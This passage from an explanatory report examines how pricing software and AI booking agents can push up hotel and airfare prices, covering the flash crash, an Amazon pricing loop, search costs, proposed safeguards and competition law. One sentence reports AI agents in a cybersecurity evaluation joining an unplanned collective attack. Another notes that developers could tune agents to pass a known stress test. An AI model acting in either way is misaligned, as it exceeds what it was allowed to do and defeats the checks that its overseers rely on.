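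These data show that the conditions in the model exist in real markets. The conclusion that unequal speed raises prices still comes from the model, because the retailers did not switch from equal to unequal speeds during the study.

Comparing prices does not fully protect the buyer. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes a shopper who finds the same pack of allergy tablets at $17, $14 and $13. She buys the cheapest and thinks she has paid the competitive price, but all three prices may be above it. An AI agent that checked both hotels in the hotel example would book the $149 room and report that it had saved $15, although the rate would have been $140 if the hotels had been equally fast.

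Differences in repricing speed could also concentrate demand on slower sellers after an event that affects the whole market. In the hour after an airport closes, a hotel that reprices every 90 seconds can change its rate 40 times before one that reprices hourly changes its rate once. Agents looking for the cheapest room would keep finding the slower hotel, which could sell out at its old rate while the faster one still had rooms.

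### Older software and human buyers

Most of these systems differ greatly from language-model agents. RealPage's software estimates how sensitive tenants are to rent, and the airline used a formula. People also stayed involved. Property managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommendations and turned down the rest. In the laboratory, a few lines of instructions changed the prices that language models charged. Data on these older systems cannot show whether that would happen in a real market.

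Mistakes about which sellers had adopted pricing software also affect the estimates. Some petrol stations counted as adopters may have changed how they priced for reasons unrelated to software. The rental data list each building's management company as of 2019, so some buildings count as adopters before an adopting company had taken them over. Calder-Wang and Kim expect this to make the measured gap between adopters and other buildings too small. Their rent data are also annual, so they could not show a one-night surge.

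The buyers in these markets were human drivers and tenants, and AI agents might be much more sensitive to price. A landlord with one building earns the most when the markup, as a share of the rent, equals 1 divided by the percentage of demand lost when the rent rises by 1%. For the typical building in the rental study, that markup is 1/3.26, or about 31%. If agents made tenants twice as sensitive, it would fall to about 15%. Travellers' agents could lower hotel rates in the same way on an ordinary night. But on the night of an airport closure, they could also hold spare rooms and rebook within seconds, and the drivers and tenants did nothing comparable.

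## Incidents in automated markets and in travel

Pricing software cost drivers and tenants money over months or years. Automated markets can also go wrong within minutes, and the best-documented case is the crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they reacted to one another faster than people could intervene.

### The flash crash

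Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash for almost five months. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to one large order that reached an already unsettled market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

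Worries about European government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. in New York. Unfilled orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares, had also fallen by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took price into account.

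High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts at a time. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 while trading heavily with one another.

That extra trading sped up the original sale. If, for example, the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders double that volume by reselling the same contracts to each other, the program sells 3,600, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

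The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. In the next 14 seconds, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that time, but their net purchases came to only about 200 contracts. The orders waiting to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through until an auction set a new opening price. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the price rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes.

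The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, mostly while the price was recovering. A large sale alone therefore does not explain the fall, which also depended on how many traders were willing to buy.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused trading when prices moved too far, so staff could check for bad data or unexpected news. These pauses were sensible for each firm, but a significant number of firms then withdrew at the same time. For some customers' orders to sell at any price, the only bids left were placeholders, as low as one cent.

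After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes earlier. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The withdrawal could recur most easily in travel. A hotel's software might stop selling rooms when bookings arrive unusually fast, in case a faulty feed has sent the wrong rate. That is a reasonable precaution for one hotel, but if every hotel near a closed airport used it, the town would appear full while hundreds of rooms stood empty. Fast reselling is less of a risk for flights, because an airline ticket carries the passenger's name, so agents cannot pass it back and forth.

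Travel software could also count activity as demand, much as the selling program used volume to gauge whether the market could absorb more contracts. If each stranded traveller's agent searches 100 times, a program that forecasts demand from searches will greatly overestimate the number of guests unless its developers have corrected for agents.

### Why the cause is still in dispute

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It classed 16 of more than 15,000 trading accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

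The fast traders also behaved much as they had before. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price did not change when the market crashed on 6 May. Their programs had behaved much the same way on 5 May without a crash, which makes the event a good real-world example of an emergent outcome.

The fast traders' share of the blame is less clear. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The abstract of the 2017 version omits that conclusion and reports only that their trading pattern did not change. The regulators' account of the E-mini drew on an early version of this research, so neither independently confirms the other.

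The regulators did not name the mutual fund company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day. Its 35,000 contracts were less than half of the roughly 80,000 that long-term sellers sold, net of purchases, between 2:32 and 2:45.

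Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders found the official explanation unconvincing. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller had only waited for buyers to come to it. But two economists, Menkveld and Yueshen, studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were to sell immediately at the market price. Others detected unusual trading in the hours before the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

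Investigators had a complete record of E-mini trades from a single exchange and still could not establish the cause. To explain a night of unusual activity in the travel market, they would have to combine records from airlines, hotels, distributors and online agencies. They would also need data on searches and cancelled holds that never became bookings.

### A book for $23 million

The next case involved only two sellers, each following one simple rule. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), describes an Amazon search for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic but out-of-print biology book. The search found 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

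Eisen kept checking and worked out the rules, which Adweek quotes from his post. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If B is bordeebook's price, one full round gives:

next B = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B = 1.2684 × B

The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day:

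| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

After ten rounds, the formula gives a price within about $60 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that Eisen recorded. The loop had probably been running for weeks by the time he found it. If bordeebook had started at $100, its price would have taken 42 rounds to reach $2.2 million.

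Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath seems to have wanted to undercut its rival slightly. According to AskWoody, Eisen guessed that the other seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a profit. The prices grew exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been 0.95 and both prices would have fallen each day.

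The price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed the problem, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011). The next day profnath charged $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's price. If profnath had then gone back to its old rule, it would next have charged $134.74 and the climb would have started again. A week later, only bordeebook still listed a new copy, for $976.98.

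There is no sign that anyone paid millions for the book, and a traveller would not pay that much for a room, but a smaller loop would be harder to spot. Suppose one hotel sets its rate 2% below its neighbour's, while the neighbour, which has better reviews, sets its rate 5% above the first hotel's. Each round multiplies both rates by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029. If both hotels reprice every hour, their rates nearly double in a day, and a guest could easily mistake the increase for busy-weekend pricing.

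Hotels can prevent this by setting a maximum rate. Airlines that choose among fares filed in advance already have a maximum, because the program can't charge more than the most expensive filed fare. That protection weakens as airlines start to calculate a new price for each request.

### Fares when Southwest stopped flying

In the last week of December 2022, a winter storm disrupted air travel across the United States. Most airlines recovered, but Southwest cancelled more than two thirds of its flights every day from Monday to Wednesday, while its rivals cancelled about 2% (Mollman, 2022, *The Southwest Airlines debacle made (some of) its rivals do the unthinkable*). An airline analyst blamed outdated technology that Southwest had put off replacing.

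Stranded Southwest passengers looked for seats on other airlines during a holiday week and complained about the fares. One posted a screenshot of one-way tickets from San Diego to Orlando for more than $2,000. United and American then capped their fares in some cities, and the US transportation secretary urged other carriers to do the same. Southwest planned to return to a normal schedule on 30 December.

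Ordinary revenue management would produce this kind of surge without any software fault, as in the earlier example of a fare that rose from $205 to $600. The caps show that airline staff could override these prices within days.

A screenshot is very weak evidence about fares in general, though. It shows what some airlines were asking on one route at one moment, but not how many people paid those fares or what the same seats would have cost that week without the Southwest cancellations. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare how fares changed after the cancellations on routes that Southwest served with how they changed on similar routes that it did not serve.

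### Fares after the Gulf hubs closed

A much larger shock began on 28 February 2026, when US and Israeli strikes on Iran led several countries to close their airspace. Kumar, in *Flights disrupted, airfares rise amid Iran war*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that around 40 million passengers a year, about a third of air traffic between Asia and Europe, normally change planes in the Gulf. By 12 March, airlines had cancelled more than 46,000 flights.

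The Nation Thailand's *Asia airlines gain as Middle East disruption sends Europe-Asia fares soaring* (2026) and The Business Times' *Surging air fares upend global travel as peak season nears*, both relying largely on Bloomberg, reported fares such as these:

| Economy ticket | Reported fare | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| London–Singapore, one way, 5 March | About $8,540, up more than 900% | The same trip in late March |
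| Bangkok–London, one way | More than 70,000 baht | An average of just over 30,000 baht |
| Singapore–London, return, early April | Nearly triple | Two weeks earlier |
| Sydney–London, return, 3 to 10 April | Up more than 80% | Two weeks earlier |

The first figure exaggerates the change in fares because it compares a flight leaving almost immediately with flights several weeks away, and last-minute seats usually cost more even in peacetime. The Sydney and Singapore comparisons are better because they track fares for the same travel dates and exclude flights through the closed Gulf airports. But they still measure the price of the next available seat, which can triple when most passengers on the plane have paid the old fare.

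Lost capacity probably explains much of the rise. One aviation consultant told Bloomberg that up to half of the seats on some routes had disappeared. The eight Middle Eastern airlines that suspended flights in Thailand had been carrying more than 10,000 passengers a day from the country. Thai Airways' seats to Europe reportedly sold out for the following week.

Later reports fit this explanation. By July, Asian airlines were losing some of the extra passengers and higher fares they had gained on European routes, as Gulf airlines restored flights and offered lower prices, according to AsiaOne's *Asian airlines' Europe windfall fades as Gulf rivals rebound* (2026).

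*Airfares to West still high with Mid-East war* (Liang, 2026) reports that in 2025 a direct flight from the Asia-Pacific region to the West cost 18% more than one with a stop in the Middle East. By October 2026, the premium was back to that level, although fares in general were still high. If travellers had still been competing for scarce seats that avoided the Gulf, the premium should have been higher than in 2025. The remaining increase in fares therefore probably came mainly from something that affected both kinds of flight.

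Higher fuel prices could well explain the 23% increase in fares. Hong (2026), in *Airlines are trading nearly 23% higher ticket prices for emptier planes*, reports that jet fuel had risen by more than 90% since February. Fuel can make up as much as a third of an airline's operating costs, according to Bloomberg's *‘Horrendously High’ Fares, Bomb Fears Upend Spring Travel Plans*. At that upper limit, a 90% rise in fuel prices would raise operating costs by 30%, enough to account for the fare increase without any effect from pricing software.

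Fares also rose far from the closed airspace. The average US domestic fare reached $428, which Scripps News' *US airfares are at their highest in years* (2026) attributed largely to fuel. In the United Arab Emirates, airlines also had to fly longer routes, and Gokulan's *UAE airfares could stay high through much of 2026* reported in August that fares might not fall for months.

### Could pricing software have added to the increase?

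The published fares cannot show whether revenue management software contributed to the higher prices. Airlines used the software before, during and after the closure, so there is no group of similar airlines without it for comparison. The fall in fares after the Gulf airlines returned does not rule out an effect, because if the software had overreacted to the shortage, its contribution would probably have faded as the shortage eased.

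A jump in fuel prices leads to higher fares and emptier planes even when airlines aren't coordinating, because they pass on some of the cost and some people decide not to fly. In the apartment study, higher rents and emptier buildings in a slump would have been a sign of coordination. An investigator who applied that test to airlines without accounting for fuel could wrongly accuse them of coordinating.

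Better data could separate the causes. If two airlines on the same route had the same number of seats left but reacted at different speeds, the difference in their fares would suggest how much the software added. An airline could also rerun its own software on that week's bookings, with the old demand forecast held fixed, to see which fares it would have offered.

AI agents are unlikely to have caused the March surge, since they completed very few bookings even in the autumn. The March fares are therefore best used as a baseline. The next time a large hub closes, lost seats and fuel costs alone could raise fares just as much, so anyone blaming agents would need to show a larger increase.

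### The cost of searching without limit

There is already evidence from outside markets that a large population of agents can act collectively. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack that nobody had planned, though they were, in Baronchelli's words, "one population with one owner". Travel companies now report a much more mundane collective effect, which is the number of searches agents make.

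The travel industry tracks the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches a travel system answers for each booking. Burke, who works for OAG, a company that sells flight data, gives rough figures for flights in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*.

| Period | Searches per ticket sold |
|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | 100 to 200 |
| 2005–2015 | About 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 2015 to mid-2026 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
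| Projection for 2026 | Up to 200,000 |

A figure of 10,000 searches per ticket sold includes far more than the buyer's own searches. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* puts the number of searches a person makes for one trip at 10 to 20. But a comparison site passes each search on to many airlines and agencies. A search for a whole month of fares can also take about 450 separate requests, for instance one for each combination of 30 departure dates and 15 lengths of stay. The total includes searches by people who never buy, too.

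Most of the hundredfold rise since the early years of online booking therefore came before AI agents. The further tenfold jump to 200,000 is a projection by the travel technology companies Amadeus and Sabre, cited by Burke. It depends on agents searching far more persistently than people do. An agent told to find a fare under €600 can keep checking day and night until one appears.

Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the Etihad Airways website for one ticket. The agent collected 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range and every stopover on four routes.

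One search can return many fare options. If each returned 50, Shankar's agent would have made about 17,600 searches, close to the current industry average per ticket. But that average includes searches by people who didn't buy. The case shows how much one person can now request at almost no personal cost, but it is little evidence of how many people do it.

### How a free search becomes everyone's cost

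Skift's *The Two-Sided AI Squeeze That Only Travel Faces* points out that each search costs the airline or hotel money whether or not it leads to a booking. The airline may have to check live availability, apply the fare rules and assemble an offer. This cost was probably one commercial reason United blocked outside agents.

A simple calculation shows why agents could search too much. Suppose fares for a trip vary evenly between $400 and $600, and each search reveals one of them at random. After n searches, the lowest fare found is, on average:

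lowest fare = 400 + 200 / (n + 1)

Suppose also that each search costs the airline a hundredth of a cent. That figure is invented, but it lets us compare what a traveller gains with what the airline pays:

| Searches | Lowest fare found, on average | Cost to the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $409.52 | $0.002 |
| 200 | $401.00 | $0.02 |
| 1,400 | $400.14 | $0.14 |
| 20,000 | $400.01 | $2.00 |
| 200,000 | $400.00 | $20.00 |

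The first 200 searches save the traveller much more than they cost the airline. After about 1,400, each extra search saves the traveller less than it costs the airline. An agent that pays nothing to search has no reason to stop there, because it still gains from saving even a hundredth of a cent. Going from 1,400 to 200,000 searches saves the traveller 14 cents and costs the airline almost $20.

The airline will probably recover at least part of that money through fares. If it recovers the full amount and every traveller uses such an agent, each pays about $20 more to save 14 cents. A traveller who alone searched less would still pay almost all of the increase, since on an airline with a million passengers this would lower the average fare by two thousandths of a cent. Travellers who still search by hand would also pay the higher fare.

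The cost could be much lower if most searches did not require a complete offer. Burke argues that a system could answer 99% of 200,000 searches with stored price ranges and calculate exact offers only for the other 2,000. That would be less work than calculating exact offers for 20,000 searches. The look-to-book ratio would rise tenfold while the main cost fell, so a high ratio alone does not prove that agents are costing airlines more.

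This argument also benefits OAG, which promotes such price ranges. Amadeus sells a filter that blocks unproductive searches, and Sabre sells a system that answers some searches from stored fares. All three companies gain if airlines expect a large increase in agent traffic. Burke says that the figures are rough estimates and that Amadeus and Sabre arrived at similar ones separately, but both companies sell products that address the problem they are measuring. Airlines' own server logs would be better evidence, especially if agent searches could be told apart from those made by people and older comparison tools.

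Heavy search traffic can affect prices even if it costs little to handle. Comparison sites, agencies, distributors and airlines all store copies of recent fares to reduce the load. A stored fare can therefore pass through several of these companies' systems before a traveller sees it, and may be out of date by then. Out-of-date fares kept the earlier two-flight market swinging when it would otherwise have settled.

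Sabre claims that its stored results match live offers 95% of the time. That is an average, and the match rate could be much lower after an airport closure, when fares change fastest. An agent that tries to book a stored $205 fare and finds it now costs $600 will probably search again, as will thousands of others. Their searches add to the system's load just when its stored prices most need refreshing. If the system responds by relying more on stored fares, more bookings will fail.

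## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

Nobody has tested any of the proposed safeguards on a travel market full of AI agents. The evidence for them comes from simulations and from other markets, such as stock exchanges, ride-hailing and apartment rentals.

### Slowing prices down

Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, as the Chicago exchange did for five seconds during the flash crash. A booking platform could likewise stop all bookings in a town for ten minutes if room rates rose by more than 30% within an hour. Staff could use the time to check for a faulty data feed.

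Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in a 1994 model, and China's stock market may have shown it in January 2016. Under new rules there, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators dropped the rules. But shares were already falling for other reasons, and the two thresholds were unusually close together.

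Other evidence on trading halts is more favourable. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) studied the Tel Aviv exchange during the 1987 crash and found that halts reduced the initial fall in prices, but not the eventual one. A US working group concluded that four market-wide pauses in March 2020 had calmed trading, but its members included the exchanges that run the system of pauses.

A platform that paused hotel bookings would also need a way to restart them. If it simply reopened, thousands of agents would return in the same second. It could instead reopen with an auction, as the Chicago exchange did, or serve the waiting agents in random order. Agents could also avoid the pause by booking on another platform. Hotels that agreed among themselves when to stop selling, or how far rates could rise, would risk breaking competition law, so a public authority would probably have to set the rule.

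A fare cap limits the price directly. United and American capped some fares voluntarily in 2022. India's government capped domestic fares at 7,500 to 18,000 rupees, depending on distance, after IndiGo's mass cancellations in December 2025.

Critics object that price caps make shortages worse, and an accident at Uber supports them. Early on New Year's Day 2015, a fault stopped Uber's software from raising prices in New York for 26 minutes. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) reports that fewer than a quarter of ride requests during the fault ended in a ride. However, the paper's lead author worked for Uber. Drivers can also start work within minutes, whereas a hotel can add few rooms in one night, so a cap on room rates would reduce supply less. It would mostly change who gets the rooms and who keeps the money.

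Choosing the right cap would be hard. In the two-room example, spare bookings pushed the rate to $259 when real demand justified $177. A cap of $177 would have removed the excess, but the authority would have needed to know within minutes that all the bookings were for only 600 travellers. The cap would also have left the spare bookings in place, so 100 travellers would still have had no room.

An authority could also limit how often hotels change their rates. In the earlier example of a fast hotel and a slow one, both rates returned to $140 when the hotels changed them at the same time. If hotels could change rates only on the hour, stored prices would also stay accurate until the next hour. But developers would soon program agents to search on the hour, and the two-flight market was less stable when every traveller reconsidered at once.

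### Charging for spare bookings and endless searches

A $20 cancellation fee eliminated the shortage in the two-room example, but it also penalised travellers whose plans had changed. Hotels could avoid that by asking for a deposit only on the second room a traveller holds for the same night. So far, the only evidence for the deposit is arithmetic. A booking platform could test it by requiring the deposit for a random half of second bookings and comparing how many guests turn up with and without it.

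US rules require airlines to hold a fare, or allow free cancellation, for 24 hours if the traveller books at least a week before departure. This would not stop airlines from requiring deposits on last-minute bookings, such as those made for the next flight out on the night an airport closes.

For searches, the equivalent is a small charge. In the earlier example, fares varied evenly between $400 and $600, and one more search after the first n lowered the best fare found by an average of 200 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)] dollars. An agent that pays q dollars per search should stop when that saving drops below q, which happens at about n = √(200/q):

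| Charge per search | Searches made | Lowest fare found, on average | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 cents | 1,413 | $400.14 | $0.14 |
| 0.1 cents | 446 | $400.45 | $0.45 |
| 1 cent | 140 | $401.42 | $1.40 |
| 10 cents | 44 | $404.44 | $4.40 |

A charge of one cent per request would cut an agent's searches from 200,000 to 140 and cost the traveller less than $3. It would hurt comparison sites more, because a search for a whole month of fares can take 450 requests, or $4.50, and most visitors never buy. The sites might respond by storing fares for longer or leaving out small airlines.

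An airline could limit the number of searches instead, but a program can get around a limit by posing as many different users. Similarly, an agent can avoid a deposit on a second room by booking the two rooms on different platforms. All these measures work better if sellers can tell whom an agent represents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that markets for AI agents may need strict rules on credentials, registration and monitoring.

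Identifying agents would let platforms match two bookings to one traveller, and let airlines count agents' searches separately from people's. But it would also give companies a detailed record of each traveller's plans, and a seller that recognised an agent known for taking the first offer could charge it more.

Blocking agents, as United has done for bookings, is simpler. It lowers sellers' cost of handling searches and prevents mistaken purchases by agents, but buyers then find it harder to compare fares. With the same invented fares, a person who checks four by hand pays $440 on average, about $39 more than an agent that makes 140 searches. If most buyers compare less, sellers have less reason to cut prices.

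The loss depends on how well agents compare offers, and the buyers in Microsoft's simulated market mostly did not compare them well. Agents also have benefits besides price. When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2026), said that personal agents could save people time and help them reach services more easily. Southwest's approach keeps much of the benefit because travellers can still search through ChatGPT, although they must pay on the airline's own site.

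### Making agents less alike

The obvious remedy for a flaw that many agents share is to use models from several suppliers, but this helps only if those models make different mistakes. Suppose K suppliers have equal shares of a large market. Let w be the correlation between the errors of two agents from the same supplier, and b the correlation between agents from different suppliers. The average correlation is then:

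r = b + (w − b) / K

Suppose the errors of agents from the same supplier have a correlation, w, of 0.5. If all the agents come from one supplier, the error in their average estimate is typically 71% as large as one agent's error. Using five suppliers lowers that to 42% if the correlation between errors of agents from different suppliers, b, is 0.1, but only to 68% if b is 0.45. With b at 0.45, even a hundred suppliers would leave it at about 67%.

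The trading study by Ross and colleagues suggests that b may be high for leading models, since sharing a provider made no significant difference. Baronchelli also cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study that found that different language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. Suppliers train their models on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways, which may explain part of the similarity.

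Different models can also share a bias. In a study by Laurito and colleagues that Baronchelli describes, language-model assistants favoured products with descriptions written by a language model more than people did. A guesthouse owner who writes her own description could therefore lose bookings from several suppliers' agents at once.

Using more than one data source would protect against a false report that the hotels near an airport are full, provided the second source does not copy the first. It would also add to the search load.

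An easier option is to have agents choose at random among options that suit the client about equally well. Suppose 300 agents rank the same 60-room hotel first, but their clients would be nearly as happy with any of four other 60-room hotels. If each agent picks one of the five at random, every hotel gets about 60 requests, give or take seven, and only a few agents have to try again. Some clients would get their fifth choice, so a developer might worry about losing customers to a rival whose agent always tried the favourite.

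### What competition law covers

Price-fixing law generally requires an agreement between competitors. Recent US measures focus on competitors that use the same pricing program, as many landlords did with RealPage. The federal government sued RealPage in 2024, and the company agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms:

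- When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' private data, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

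A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was continuing, as WSOC-TV reported.

The symmetry rule would be useful for hotels too. Suppose software can raise a room rate by up to 10% a day but lower it by no more than 2%. If demand swings enough that the rate rises by the full 10% one day and falls by the full 2% the next, the rate climbs by 7.8% every two days, even though demand has no upward trend. With a limit of 5% in both directions, the rate would barely change.

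The 12-month rule would fit travel less well than apartments, where most leases last a year. A hotel's most sensitive data are its bookings for future nights, because a rival that knows how full the hotel is for next Friday can judge how much to charge that night. The Department of Justice says that limits on data have to suit the industry.

LBC's *Hotel chains and data firm under investigation over possible information sharing* reported in March 2026 that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was investigating whether Hilton, Marriott and InterContinental had shared sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar. The CMA stressed that nobody should assume the companies had broken the law. CoStar said it was surprised, because companies and governments had used the tool for decades.

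California went further with AB 325, a law in force since 1 January 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that the law covers any pricing method that has two or more users and draws on competitors' data, and that it does not expressly exempt public data. Companies may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and they may not pressure others into following its recommendations. Criminal fines for companies can exceed $6 million.

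Under AB 325, a complaint also need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The Las Vegas hotel guests lost their main claim because they had too few facts to suggest an agreement, so a similar case under California law might get further. But Cleary Gottlieb notes that it is unclear how much this rule differs from the federal standard.

None of this applies to two hotels that each run their own software and separately arrive at high prices, as Calvano's programs did. California's law does not cover a company's own program that uses only the company's own data, and Hansen's programs reached high prices under that condition. The law also would not cover a private program that tracks a rival's public prices, as long as the program has only one user and there is no agreement.

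EU law has a similar gap, because it prohibits agreements and concerted practices but lets companies adapt independently to their rivals' prices. The European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*.

The UK has more power to act because the CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that any company broke the law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* says that UK regulators are assessing whether this and other existing powers could apply to networks of AI agents. Companies that break competition law face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). On 16 November, the CMA and three other regulators sent ministers a joint letter about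 the responsible development of personal agents.

A new law to close the gap would need a workable definition of the offence. A ban on high prices would catch hotels that charge more because they are full. A ban on punishing rivals for cutting prices would be more precise, and a regulator could test for it as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching how the others respond. But the test might also catch ordinary price matching, which customers usually welcome.

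### Testing a market in advance

A stress test for travel could simulate an airport closure in a town full of agents running on the models that travellers use. Researchers would compare the peak room rate with the rate if each traveller had made only one booking, and count the rooms left booked but empty. They could repeat the test with deposits, a fare cap or a slower data feed, and with different numbers of agents, since a small group can behave quite differently from a large one.

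Such tests can find useful changes. In the freight experiment, showing shippers each carrier's free space mostly prevented the first-day crowd. Passing a test would still be weak reassurance, because developers could tune their agents to a known test, much as training raised a small model's score in Karten and colleagues' markets.

More tests of this kind may follow from a fund of up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced it on 11 June, together with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports it. The fund covers four areas:

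- realistic test environments, including virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents behave, and how their networks fail or become volatile
- secure systems for agents' identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor agents in use and reduce collective harm

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, projects last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million each, so the fund could pay for only about ten projects of the largest size. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to choose recipients in autumn 2026. Neither organisation's description of the fund names any recipients. Even if the grants are awarded on schedule, few projects would finish before late 2027.

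A test is useful only if someone can act on the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government published on 10 August, sorts agents by how much governance they share. One organisation may control all the agents, several may follow agreed rules in a shared environment, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

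Duplicate hotel bookings could arise in all three settings. An online agency can stop its own agents from holding two rooms for one client. A booking platform can require every company that uses it to identify its travellers. When agents book directly on hundreds of hotel websites, no single company can see the duplicates. Reid and colleagues find that control moves further from the individual organisation with each setting, towards shared rules and public infrastructure. They identify who could act on each risk, but make no policy recommendations.

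### Who would set the rules

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade. Such an economy can be planned or emerge by accident, and it can be sealed off from the human economy or open to it. Unless something changes, they expect one that emerges by accident and is very open, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. No company can seal it off alone, because its openness depends on everyone's choices together.

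A holiday booking illustrates how a planned market might work. Two agents want the same room for different clients, one who cares more about being close to the beach and one who cares more about good public transport. The agents bid in a special currency, and the one that gives way receives a payment it can spend on its client's other requests. If everyone started with the same amount of this currency, wealthy travellers could not simply outbid the rest.

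Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Hotels would also want ordinary money for their rooms, so a travel market could never be completely sealed off from the wider economy.

The boundary between the two economies could be partly sealed, however. *Governing AI Economic Agency*, a 2026 workshop paper, treats it as a set of gates that regulators could control separately. In travel, for example, agents might be allowed to search freely up to a limit, hold one room without a deposit, and pay only after the traveller approves.

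Baronchelli is concerned with who gets to decide such terms. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who makes a deal for someone else, and the author, who authorised the deal and is bound by it. A traveller is the author of a booking her agent makes, but nobody authorised the going rate or the usual cancellation terms that emerge from thousands of such bookings.

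Baronchelli would divide the powers to govern AI agents among different institutions. He thinks a few platforms, each tightly controlling its own agents, are more likely to emerge than the single ruler Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder. Nobody would then be able to settle disputes between the platforms. He also asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

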